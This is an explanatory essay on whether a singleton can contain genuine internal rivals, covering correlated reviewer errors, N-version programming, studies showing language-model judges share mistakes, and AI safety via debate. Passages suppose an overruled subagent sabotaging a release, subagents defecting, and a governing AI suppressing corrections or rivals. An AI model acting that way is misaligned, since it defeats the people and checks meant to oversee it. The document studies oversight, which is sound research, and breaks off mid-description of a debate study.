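# Can a Singleton Contain Real Rivals? Independent Checking Against Internal Unity

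## What is a singleton, and why would it want rivals inside it?

A singleton is a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. A world dictatorship could qualify, and so could a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody was strong enough to thwart, or even a moral code that enough people followed and enforced for the whole world to act on it. All of these could solve coordination problems that a world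 of separate powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races or a scramble for resources in space. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

Such an agency has nobody outside it to point out its mistakes, which gives it a reason to want critics inside. But internal rivals catch errors only if they differ from the rest of the singleton in what they believe or want, and those differences may split it. No single canonical paper states this dilemma. Parts of it appear in Bostrom's writings, an exchange between the researcher Carl Shulman and the economist Robin Hanson about societies of copied minds, and later work in several fields.

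The definition of a singleton leaves room for rivals. In a mailing-list post, Bostrom (1998) wrote that the concept "does not imply a unity of mind", so a singleton could have one mind or contain many independent ones. Seven years later he compared it to a liberal democratic state, whose citizens pursue disparate goals under one government. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) wrote that a singleton must be a monolith only in the trivial sense that it has some mechanism or decision procedure for solving its internal coordination problems. The agents inside may therefore quarrel, as long as the procedure still yields a decision and the quarrel never becomes a threat that the agency cannot put down.

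### What a world without outsiders loses

Individual states often go wrong, and Bostrom's note describes what limits the damage. A state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors, and other states may invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, science and technology may filter in from abroad, and the example of more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of these checks would operate in a bad singleton, because the whole civilisation would go bad together. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* lists similar dangers for world government in the ordinary sense: less diversity and competition, no way to leave, and global despotism, which it ranks as the most serious danger but the least likely.

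These protections require different things of the failing society. A competitor can overtake or conquer it even if nobody inside understands what is wrong. Emigration requires some people to see that life is better elsewhere, and reform by example requires another society to observe. Commenting on an Econlib post (2005), a reader, Tim Worstall, asked who under a totalitarian world government would know what to compare it with, and offered ancient Egypt as a regime that lasted for thousands of years without outside pressure. Egypt did have neighbours, and at times foreign rulers, so it supports his point only loosely, but his question about comparison doesn't depend on that example.

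Hanson, in *Will World Government Rot?*, suspects that a slower kind of failure might also follow. Large software systems grow so tangled that their owners eventually discard them and write new ones. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, industries with very few firms innovate less, and empires rise and fall. Hanson asks whether global governance resembles these or open industries and biospheres, which tend to renew themselves, and he leaves the question open. These analogies cannot show that a singleton would decay. But in his cases a new program, a younger firm or a neighbouring power usually replaces whatever has decayed, and a singleton has nothing outside it to take its place. *A Brief Chat on World Government*, a dialogue on an internet forum, puts the worry more bluntly, saying that organisations without rivals decline until they are barely competent enough to survive, then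 collapse when two crises arrive together. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that the loss of variety has already begun, as hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and those to one elite culture that spans the world.

In a single bracketed sentence, Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep an internal ecology of different societies, with regional diversity, to reduce the hazard. Elsewhere in the same note, he adds that a superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary algorithms and other means to increase its internal diversity if that helped it achieve its goals. He develops neither idea, but the general practice is familiar. Hanson observes in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that governing bodies often use competition at scales smaller than their own.

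An internal ecology would restore only part of what outside rivals provide. Suppose a singleton hosts forty societies, each with a different economic system. If one stagnates while the rest prosper, everyone can see the difference. But the singleton controls the territory, so it decides how far people can move and how far the prosperous societies can expand. The arrangement also doesn't test anything the singleton holds fixed for all forty, such as its constitution, its highest goals or the picture of the world on which it bases its largest decisions. To test those, some part of the singleton has to be able to find fault with the singleton itself.

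Bostrom's suggestion is in tension with his own account of stability. In the 2004 paper, a stable singleton must regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution can arise. Bostrom thinks it could still allow novelty and experiment, and step in later if some development turned malignant. This is reasonable if the singleton judges well, but a singleton with faulty judgement may mistake a correction for a malignant development and suppress it.

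### Subagents and their errors

A subagent is a part of the singleton that forms its own beliefs and chooses its own actions. It may be a copy of the central AI, a specialised system or a department. The societies in Bostrom's ecology would be very large subagents. The singleton is coherent to the extent that its subagents together carry out one consistent set of aims. A subagent defects when it knowingly acts against those aims in favour of its own.

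Subagents can differ in their beliefs or in their goals. With belief divergence, they want the same outcome but disagree about the facts or about what will work. Two departments might both want to end a famine, but one expects a new dam to do it while the other expects the dam to fail. With goal divergence, they want different outcomes even when they agree about the facts. Both departments might accept the same harvest forecast, but one wants to feed as many people as possible this year while the other wants to save grain for people not yet born. Either difference produces genuine rivalry, meaning opposition that comes from what the agents themselves believe or want. A singleton could also create assigned rivalry by instructing one of two like-minded subagents to argue against the other.

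A simple case shows which errors each arrangement can catch. A superintelligent machine governs the world and plans to release a self-replicating organism that will remove carbon dioxide from the air. Because nobody will be able to recall the organism, the machine makes five copies of itself, has each review the plan independently, and resolves to stop if any of them objects.

Suppose first that the plan contains a random slip, such as a misplaced decimal point in the dose. A careful reader might miss it on one reading and see it on the next. If each copy has a one-in-ten chance of missing it, and the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Copies are therefore very good at catching this kind of error, even though they agree about everything that matters. Errors in the copying itself are even easier to control, and Bostrom expected error-correcting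 codes and repeated verification to reduce them to negligible levels.

Now suppose the machine falsely believes that the organism cannot survive in cold water. The five copies share this belief, so they all approve, even though they make no mistakes in their calculations. If the chance that the machine is wrong on this point is one in a hundred, the chance that it is wrong and all five copies still approve is also about one in a hundred. Using five hundred copies would not change this. A reviewer that learned about the organism from other evidence, or that models its growth in another way, might lower the chance, and it will sometimes disagree with the machine.

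A mistaken goal is harder to catch. Suppose the machine's makers told it to reach a certain concentration of carbon dioxide but neglected to mention harvests, and the plan will reach the target but ruin the harvests. Even if the copies foresee the ruin, they will approve the plan, because nothing is wrong with it by the goal they share. Judging the goal itself mistaken requires a standard outside it, such as what the makers meant or what the inhabitants could accept.

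Competence makes a mistaken goal more dangerous. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson imagines a world run by futarchy, his scheme in which people choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies. If its goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents, he writes, it might be quite effective at preventing the rise of rivals while the culture drifted comfortably towards extinction. Such a goal would not fade over time either. According to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, digital error correction could preserve stored values almost without error for millions or even billions of years. This would apply equally to a badly written goal.

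Bostrom mentions one device that comes close to a check on goals. A mind about to modify itself could appoint a copy as overseer, with authority to reverse any changes it judged to be for the worse. The copy can notice a goal that has shifted by comparing the modified mind with the original, but it can't notice a goal that was wrong from the start, because it shares that goal.

### The dilemma as an argument

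The steps are these:

1. Checking needs independent errors. A reviewer catches a mistake only if it does not make the same mistake itself.
2. Independent errors need divergence. Reviewers with the same beliefs and the same goals share whatever errors follow from them.
3. Divergence weakens coherence and invites defection.
4. A singleton must therefore give up either effective checking or unity.

Step 1 is conceptual because it follows from what checking is, and the arithmetic of the five copies only illustrates it. We need empirical evidence to know how often real reviewers fail on the same cases, which statisticians call the correlation of their errors.

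Step 2 is partly conceptual and partly empirical. The conceptual part applies to false beliefs and mistaken goals. If a verdict rests on a belief, everyone who holds that belief and reasons correctly will reach the same verdict. The step is false as a claim about all errors, since identical copies can make independent slips. It also leaves open how much a reviewer needs to diverge, and for how long. For example, five copies might study different evidence for a week, report, and then pool what they had learned. Only experience with actual reviewers can settle whether such a mild, brief difference exposes the errors that matter.

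Step 3 is almost entirely empirical, and it is the least secure of the three. Hanson supports it in his essay on rot, where he warns that larger-scale governance takes in more diverse populations, which makes consensus harder and may even lead to armed rebellion. Yet many of Bostrom's liberal democracies hold together despite a great deal of disagreement. Writers on copied minds disagree about the same point. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman foresees groups of copies ready to sacrifice themselves for the whole. Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that even perfectly matched values are compatible with quite poor coordination, and the writer Wolf Tivy claims that singletons break up. If Hanson is right, a singleton that eliminated all its internal differences might lose its critics and still fail to act as a unit.

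Belief divergence and goal divergence also carry different risks under step 3. A subagent that shares the singleton's aims has no aims of its own to defect for, but it can still harm coherence. A reviewer who is convinced that the organism will survive in cold water, and is overruled, might sabotage the release out of loyalty to their shared goal. A subagent with different goals has a motive to defect from the start, though whether it acts on that motive depends on its power, how closely others watch it and what it stands to lose.

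Even if all three steps hold, the conclusion needs one more assumption. The steps establish a trade-off in which more divergence improves checking but reduces unity. The singleton has to give up one entirely only if no amount of divergence leaves it with enough of both. Let *d*<sub>check</sub> be the smallest amount of divergence that makes checking good enough, and *d*<sub>unity</sub> the largest amount the singleton can contain and still act as one agent. The conclusion follows if *d*<sub>check</sub> is greater than *d*<sub>unity</sub>. If it is smaller, the singleton can have both at any amount of divergence between the two. Bostrom doesn't specify either amount in his writings. Using a single number for divergence is also a simplification, since differences of belief and differences of goal may not trade off against unity at the same rate.

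The answer may also depend on the kind of error. For random slips, *d*<sub>check</sub> is close to zero and the five copies are enough. To catch a false belief about the organism, the machine needs at least one reviewer that sees the facts differently, which it may be able to tolerate. To catch a mistaken goal, it seems to need a reviewer that cares about harvests for their own sake. If that reviewer were outvoted on an irreversible plan, it would have a reason to do more than object. Bostrom's proposal for keeping distant colonies loyal would remove this danger. It would give every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and verify that desire ever more strictly until the probability of defection approached zero, but the colonists would then also obey a basic law that was itself the mistake.

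## How much checking do reviewers who think alike provide?

The usual argument for adding reviewers goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 about groups that choose by majority vote between a right answer and a wrong one. Kohli (2026) explains in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that each voter must do better than chance and that the voters must err independently. The majority then becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If independent voters each do worse than chance, a large group of them will almost certainly choose wrongly.

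Independence here means that, once we fix the right answer, learning that one reviewer erred gives no information about whether another did. Two independent reviewers who are each right 99% of the time will still agree on about 98% of cases, because both are usually right. The concern is whether they make mistakes on the same cases, so a high rate of agreement is not in itself a sign of trouble.

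### The effective number of reviewers

To measure this, we give reviewers a set of cases with known answers and record a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one. The error correlation *r* is the correlation between two reviewers' lists. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases.

Suppose that *n* reviewers have equal error rates and that every pair has the same correlation *r*. If each list has variance *v*, the average of the *n* lists has variance

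*v* (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent reviewers would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of reviewers:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from survey sampling, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 for samples whose members resemble each other. A group of 100 reviewers counts as about 9 when *r* = 0.1 and about 1.7 when *r* = 0.6. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.6 even a million reviewers would count as fewer than two.

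The formula measures the variance, from case to case, in the share of reviewers who err. It doesn't give the chance that a majority errs or that at least one reviewer notices a problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) uses the formula throughout its study of AI reviewers and warns that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Two panels can have the same error rate, correlation and effective number, and still differ greatly in how many mistakes they let through.

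### Five reviewers with a shared blind spot

Take a panel of five in which each reviewer fails to see the flaw in 10% of faulty plans. If the misses are independent, the chance that three or more of the five miss the same flaw is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. Majority voting has cut the error rate by more than a factor of ten.

Suppose that 6 of those 10 percentage points come from a blind spot that all five reviewers share. They all miss the flaw in 6% of faulty plans. In the other 94%, each reviewer misses the flaw independently at a rate of 0.04/0.94, or about 4.3%, which keeps the individual miss rate at 10%. A majority almost never misses a flaw in that second group, because at least three reviewers would have to miss it independently, so the group adds only about 0.07 percentage points. The majority therefore misses about 6.1% of flaws, about seven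 times as many as before. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot cannot bring that rate below 6%.

The correlation in this example is about 0.57, so the five reviewers count as about 1.5 independent ones. But the same correlation can arise in another way. Suppose that about 16% of faulty plans are misleading, that each reviewer independently misses the flaw in 62% of the misleading ones, and that no reviewer misses a flaw in the other plans. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, and *r* is still 0.57. But each reviewer now does worse than chance on the misleading plans, so by Condorcet's theorem, adding reviewers makes a majority more likely to miss the flaw in those plans.

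| How the misses fall | Effective number | Majority misses the flaw | All five miss the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5 | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Shared blind spot | 1.5 | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| Misleading plans | 1.5 | 11.5% | 1.4% |

In the misleading case, the majority does worse than a single reviewer. The last column applies if one objection is enough to stop a plan, which was the rule for the machine that proposed to release a carbon-eating organism. This rule works well against misleading plans, because at least one reviewer usually notices the problem. It doesn't help with the blind spot, because nobody objects. It also stops some sound plans. If each reviewer independently objects to one sound plan in ten, a panel of five will stop 41% of them.

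To find out whether a singleton's reviewers can protect it, we need to know how often they fail together and whether some reviewer would have seen the problem.

### Programs written by separate teams

Engineers have long faced this question in designing aircraft and other critical systems, which often carry several copies of a component so that the rest can take over when one wears out. As *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains, physical components wear out independently, but failures caused by mistakes in a program's design may not be independent. Identical copies of a program all contain the same mistakes. N-version programming tries to avoid this by having separate teams write the same program from the same specification. The versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority's output.

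Multi-version programming relied on the assumption that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million further inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

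The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst failed on fewer than 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 such cases would be expected if programs with those failure rates had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Every shared fault that the researchers had found by then involved programs from both universities, so these faults didn't come from a single classroom.

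The kinds of faults in the programs bear on what copies can catch. One programmer's slip, using the wrong variable as an index, made the program read a coordinate of the wrong point and caused 1,297 failures in a million tests. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these shared faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry rather than to the specification. About half of all the faults they found involved two or more programs. One explanation they proposed was that compilers and tests tend to catch unique slips but miss common misconceptions.

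Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had been too small and too casual. They argued that a rigorous development process would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs entered service. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with available failure rates, and that the critics had never tested statistically for independence. They added that a NASA-led group had reached the same conclusion using 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the critics' own. This is a strong answer on the narrow question of independence, but it doesn't show that better methods could never reduce the correlation, and Knight and Leveson didn't claim that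 it did.

In the same reply, they report that voting did help. The average failure rate fell from about 700 per million inputs for single programs to 40 for groups of three. This is a large gain, but if the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about one per million.

In the 1980s, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained mathematically why programs written independently don't fail independently. Let *q*(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input *x*. Two programmers who never communicate will both fail on *x* with probability *q*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of *q*. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Some inputs are always harder than others, so the two versions will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

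Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended this analysis to deliberately different methods. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) summarises their view that developing the software in different ways may make the whole system more dependable. If one team uses method A and the other uses method B, the chance of a joint failure is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub>. This covariance can be negative, unlike the variance that applies when both teams use the same method. Suppose that a version made by method A has a 2% chance of failing on each input in one half of the inputs and never fails on the other half, and that the reverse is true of method B. Each method then has an average failure rate of 1%. Two versions made by method A fail together on an average of one input in 5,000, but a version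 made by A and a version made by B never fail together. A singleton would therefore gain less from separating its reviewers than from making them work in different ways.

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models that write and test software by themselves. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the common faults came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Majority voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. If programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged fewer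 than one failure, so a few clusters of programs must have failed together on the same inputs many times.

Neither experiment can establish how reviewers would behave on a decision that must almost never go wrong. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. A singleton that wanted less than one chance in a billion of a fatal mistake would have to use theory to estimate the correlation between its reviewers' errors, and that theory would come from the same minds that made the plan.

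### Language models that make the same mistakes

The closest existing evidence on artificial reviewers comes from studies of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies already use these models to grade the output of other models. Most studies compare models from different developers, so they show how much independence a panel gains from using separate systems but don't measure the correlation between exact copies.

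*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

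This is a different quantity from *r*, because it leaves out how often two models err on the same question. It still matters for checking, because anyone comparing two reviewers' wrong answers can tell that something is wrong only if the answers differ. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to grade another's. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

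Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, constructed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often merely by being right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer from the probabilities it assigns. On questions with four options, two models that are each 90% accurate would by chance both be right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 0.3% of the time. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A CAPA of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and the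 maximum is 1.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. In a separate experiment, models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. All of these results come from multiple-choice tests, and the researchers acknowledge that they found a correlation but did not identify its cause.

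In a 2026 study, Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average error correlation was 0.39, which gave the nine models an effective number of 2.18 independent reviewers. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, barely changed the effective number, which was then 2.17. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

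Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, but the annotators disagreed on many of these questions, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. Yet even on the 179 questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.67. A larger panel would hardly have helped. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on the same kind of question. The panel counted as about two when they scored each answer only as right or wrong, between 2.3 and 3.8 when they measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, and between 4.2 and 6.5 when they measured the variety in the models' errors. The panel was more varied than its votes showed, but variety alone didn't make its answers more accurate.

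Newer models are more accurate, and their errors are more alike. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, to identify the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent reviewers. The errors of five smaller models had a correlation of only 0.20.

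Two of the stronger models would err together less often than two of the smaller ones, despite their higher correlation. If two reviewers each have error rate *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, the chance that both err is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). Two of the smaller models, with an average error rate of 34%, would both err on about 16% of cases. Two of the stronger models, with an error rate of 8%, would both err on about 5%. As reviewers improve, the easy errors disappear and those that remain are more often shared, so a second opinion catches a smaller fraction of the first reviewer's errors.

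Results are less comforting on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences collected for safety training, where the right answer depends more on what people value. The three strong models agreed with the human labels only 71% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. By the same formula, two of them would err together on about 21% of cases, slightly more often than two of the smaller models. A majority vote among the three matched the labels 68% of the time, which is worse than their average member, as with the misleading plans above. The labels may be questionable, so this is weak evidence that the models were mistaken. But it does suggest that more capable reviewers may still agree with each other and disagree with the people whose values they are supposed to apply.

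Hossain and colleagues also tested near-copies by training the same small model twice with different random seeds, the starting numbers for the random choices made in training. The two versions had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second version to a panel raised the panel's effective number by only 0.11. Exact copies should be even more alike. Given the same input and the same random numbers, they return the same answer, so *r* is 1. If the random numbers differ, their answers can differ only through the model's random choices.

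Weaker reviewers were a better source of independence. The correlation between a strong model and a small one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six strong ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83, although a majority vote of just the three best models was still more accurate on that dataset. Li and colleagues found that replacing at most two members of a small panel could improve both its variety and its accuracy, even though the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd of the 32 models individually. A singleton might therefore learn something from less capable reviewers, which would also be easier to contain. But tests on existing models can't show whether such reviewers could follow a superintelligent plan well enough to find its flaws.

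### Which errors can copies catch?

The figures so far understate what copies can do, because they come from reviewers who all perform the same task. A singleton would usually have one copy produce a plan and another check it, and checking is often much easier. Finding the two prime factors of a number with hundreds of digits may be practically impossible, but anyone can multiply two proposed factors and see whether the answer is right. A copy that would have made the same mistake in searching for the factors can still detect it by multiplying. Goel and colleagues note that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks where validating a solution is easier than generating it, though they suggest that the advantage may be larger when the models differ more.

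This reply is strongest for random slips such as the misplaced decimal point, which a fresh copy has no reason to repeat. It is also strong when a mistake leads to a contradiction. If the plan uses one growth rate for the organism in its third chapter and another in its ninth, a copy can notice the conflict without any beliefs of its own about growth rates. A copy can also catch a faulty step in a proof or a program that doesn't meet its specification.

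Copies can correct even a false belief that they all share if they test it. The machine in the earlier example believed that its organism could not survive in cold water. If its copies put some in a cold tank, their beliefs won't affect whether the organism survives. Studying different evidence may also give copies good reasons to disagree. Liu (2026) similarly argues in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, from theory and simulations, that five agents with the same model, instructions and information may be less diverse than two with different models and independent evidence.

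But someone has to think of the test, and a shared belief influences which tests seem worth running. Copies that are certain about cold water may see no point in the tank test. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind the correlated failures. They plausibly suggest that this is because test designers are prone to the same misconceptions as programmers. A rule that copies must test every assumption would help with the assumptions they can list, but not with those they don't notice making or with effects that appear only after a worldwide release.

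Ease of checking also doesn't help when the goal is mistaken, because copies that share the goal will approve the plan even if they clearly foresee that it will ruin harvests. Telling the copies to argue against the plan, or rewarding them for every error they find, might make them search harder, but they would still need a standard that counts the ruined harvests as an error.

The second step of the dilemma, that independent errors need divergence, therefore has exceptions besides random slips, since copies can also catch contradictions and any false belief they happen to test. They can't be relied on to catch a false belief that also determines what they test, but a small amount of divergence may be enough to catch it. Suppose one of the five reviewers who share a blind spot on 6% of faulty plans is replaced by a reviewer who lacks the blind spot but still misses 10% of flaws at random.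 If the panel decides by majority, this changes almost nothing, because the other four outvote the new reviewer and about 6.1% of flaws still get through. If a single objection can stop the plan, the figure falls to about 0.6%. The singleton gets this tenfold improvement only if it lets one dissenter block what everyone else wants to do.

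## Can agents that agree be made to argue as rivals?

A singleton may want criticism without containing anyone who truly disagrees. Assigned rivalry seems to offer this, because one copy attacks a plan on orders and then returns to agreement when the argument ends. If such a critic finds as many mistakes as a sincere opponent would, the singleton can check its plans well and keep its unity.

John Stuart Mill doubted that secondhand objections are as good as sincere ones. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that people who know only their own side of a question know little even of that. Hearing the other side from their own teachers doesn't help much, because the teachers put it in their own words and add the refutation. People need to hear objections "from persons who actually believe them", who will defend them in earnest. But if an important truth has no opponents, Mill wrote, we should imagine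 some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. A singleton whose members all agree would be in this position, because its only opponents would be ones it appointed.

### Appointed critics and sincere ones

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared sincere dissenters with people playing devil's advocate in experiments on small groups. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the rest of the group either did not know what the devil's advocate believed, knew that the advocate agreed with the position he or she was arguing, or knew that the advocate believed the opposite. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better thinking than the advocate in all three cases. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), they found that people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further support for the view they already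 held.

The advocates who believed their own side had the same convictions as the sincere dissenters, so Mill's point about earnestness can't explain the whole difference. Part of it seems to come from the listeners, who may take an objection less seriously when they know that someone's role required it. That effect might not carry over to machines, which could perhaps judge an argument without regard to who made it. The experiments also looked mainly at the ideas people came up with, not at whether they caught an error in a plan, so they don't show how many real flaws an appointed critic would find.

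### Two copies and a weaker judge

The best-known scheme of this kind in AI research comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. They wanted people to be able to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and they proposed a game with the following steps:

1. Two agents receive the same question, such as whether to carry out a plan.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
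3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, and each agent learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

The same neural network can play both sides of a debate and improve by playing against itself, as chess and Go programs have done. The debaters are then two copies with opposite rewards. Unlike in a trial or a school debating contest, neither has to defend an answer it thinks is false.

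A judge can settle a debate about a question that is far too hard for the judge to answer alone. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also give a figure for each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob, the other debater, points to it. Alice then divides that half in two and gives a figure for each part, and Bob again points to a wrong one. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing about a single number. Alice might have to claim that 91 is prime, for example, and the judge can see that it is 7 × 13. The judge only has to add and to test one number, yet Alice cannot defend any false total against an opponent who knows the right one.

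In the theory of computation, a judge limited to quickly checking a proposed answer can handle the class of problems called NP. The same judge can handle PSPACE by hearing a debate between two perfect players. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger, covering every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since neither people nor trained networks are perfect players.

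"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a network that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then two players who could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% when its opponent didn't have to name a digit in advance.

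The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper acknowledges that whether this is true depends on the setting. Even where it is true, it covers only falsehoods that the opponent can recognise. In the digit game, the honest player could recognise a lie because it had seen the picture. Two copies that share a false belief are not lying when they state it, and neither has a refutation ready. If Alice and Bob both count 1 as a prime, both arrive at 78,499, and Bob sees no wrong figure to point out.

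Opposite rewards do change where the copies look, though. A copy that reviews a plan in good faith can stop when it feels satisfied. Bob loses if he stops there, so he has a reason to keep searching for a flaw in a plan he thinks is sound. The outcome also depends on the judge. Irving and colleagues worry that people may believe what they want to hear, and that Bob's case may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. A singleton could close that gap by appointing a copy as judge, but the copy would bring the debaters' beliefs to the verdict.

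### Does the arguing help the judge?

Most experiments compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer and is right about half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 after hearing either a debate or a single adviser. Among people who started with mainstream views, 22.9% switched from a right answer to a wrong one after hearing a single adviser, compared with 8.6% after a debate. Hearing an opponent therefore gave them some protection against a persuasive adviser who was wrong.

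Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the singleton's situation in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image molecules). One copy had to defend a true statement and the other a false one, whatever the model itself believed. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, while judges who heard a single adviser did not improve. Debate between copies that presumably agreed with each other could therefore correct people's mistakes, but the judges still chose wrongly 42.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

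Results were mixed when AI models did the judging. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that might be due to chance. In most of the settings Carro and colleagues tried, AI judges did not improve nearly as much as people did. One possible reason is that some of these judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could correct few mistakes and risked confusing them about answers they had right.

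In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a weaker AI judge. One instance of a model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another instance of the same model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. They tried five pairings of a strong model with a weak judge and compared the results with those of a judge that heard only from the proposer.

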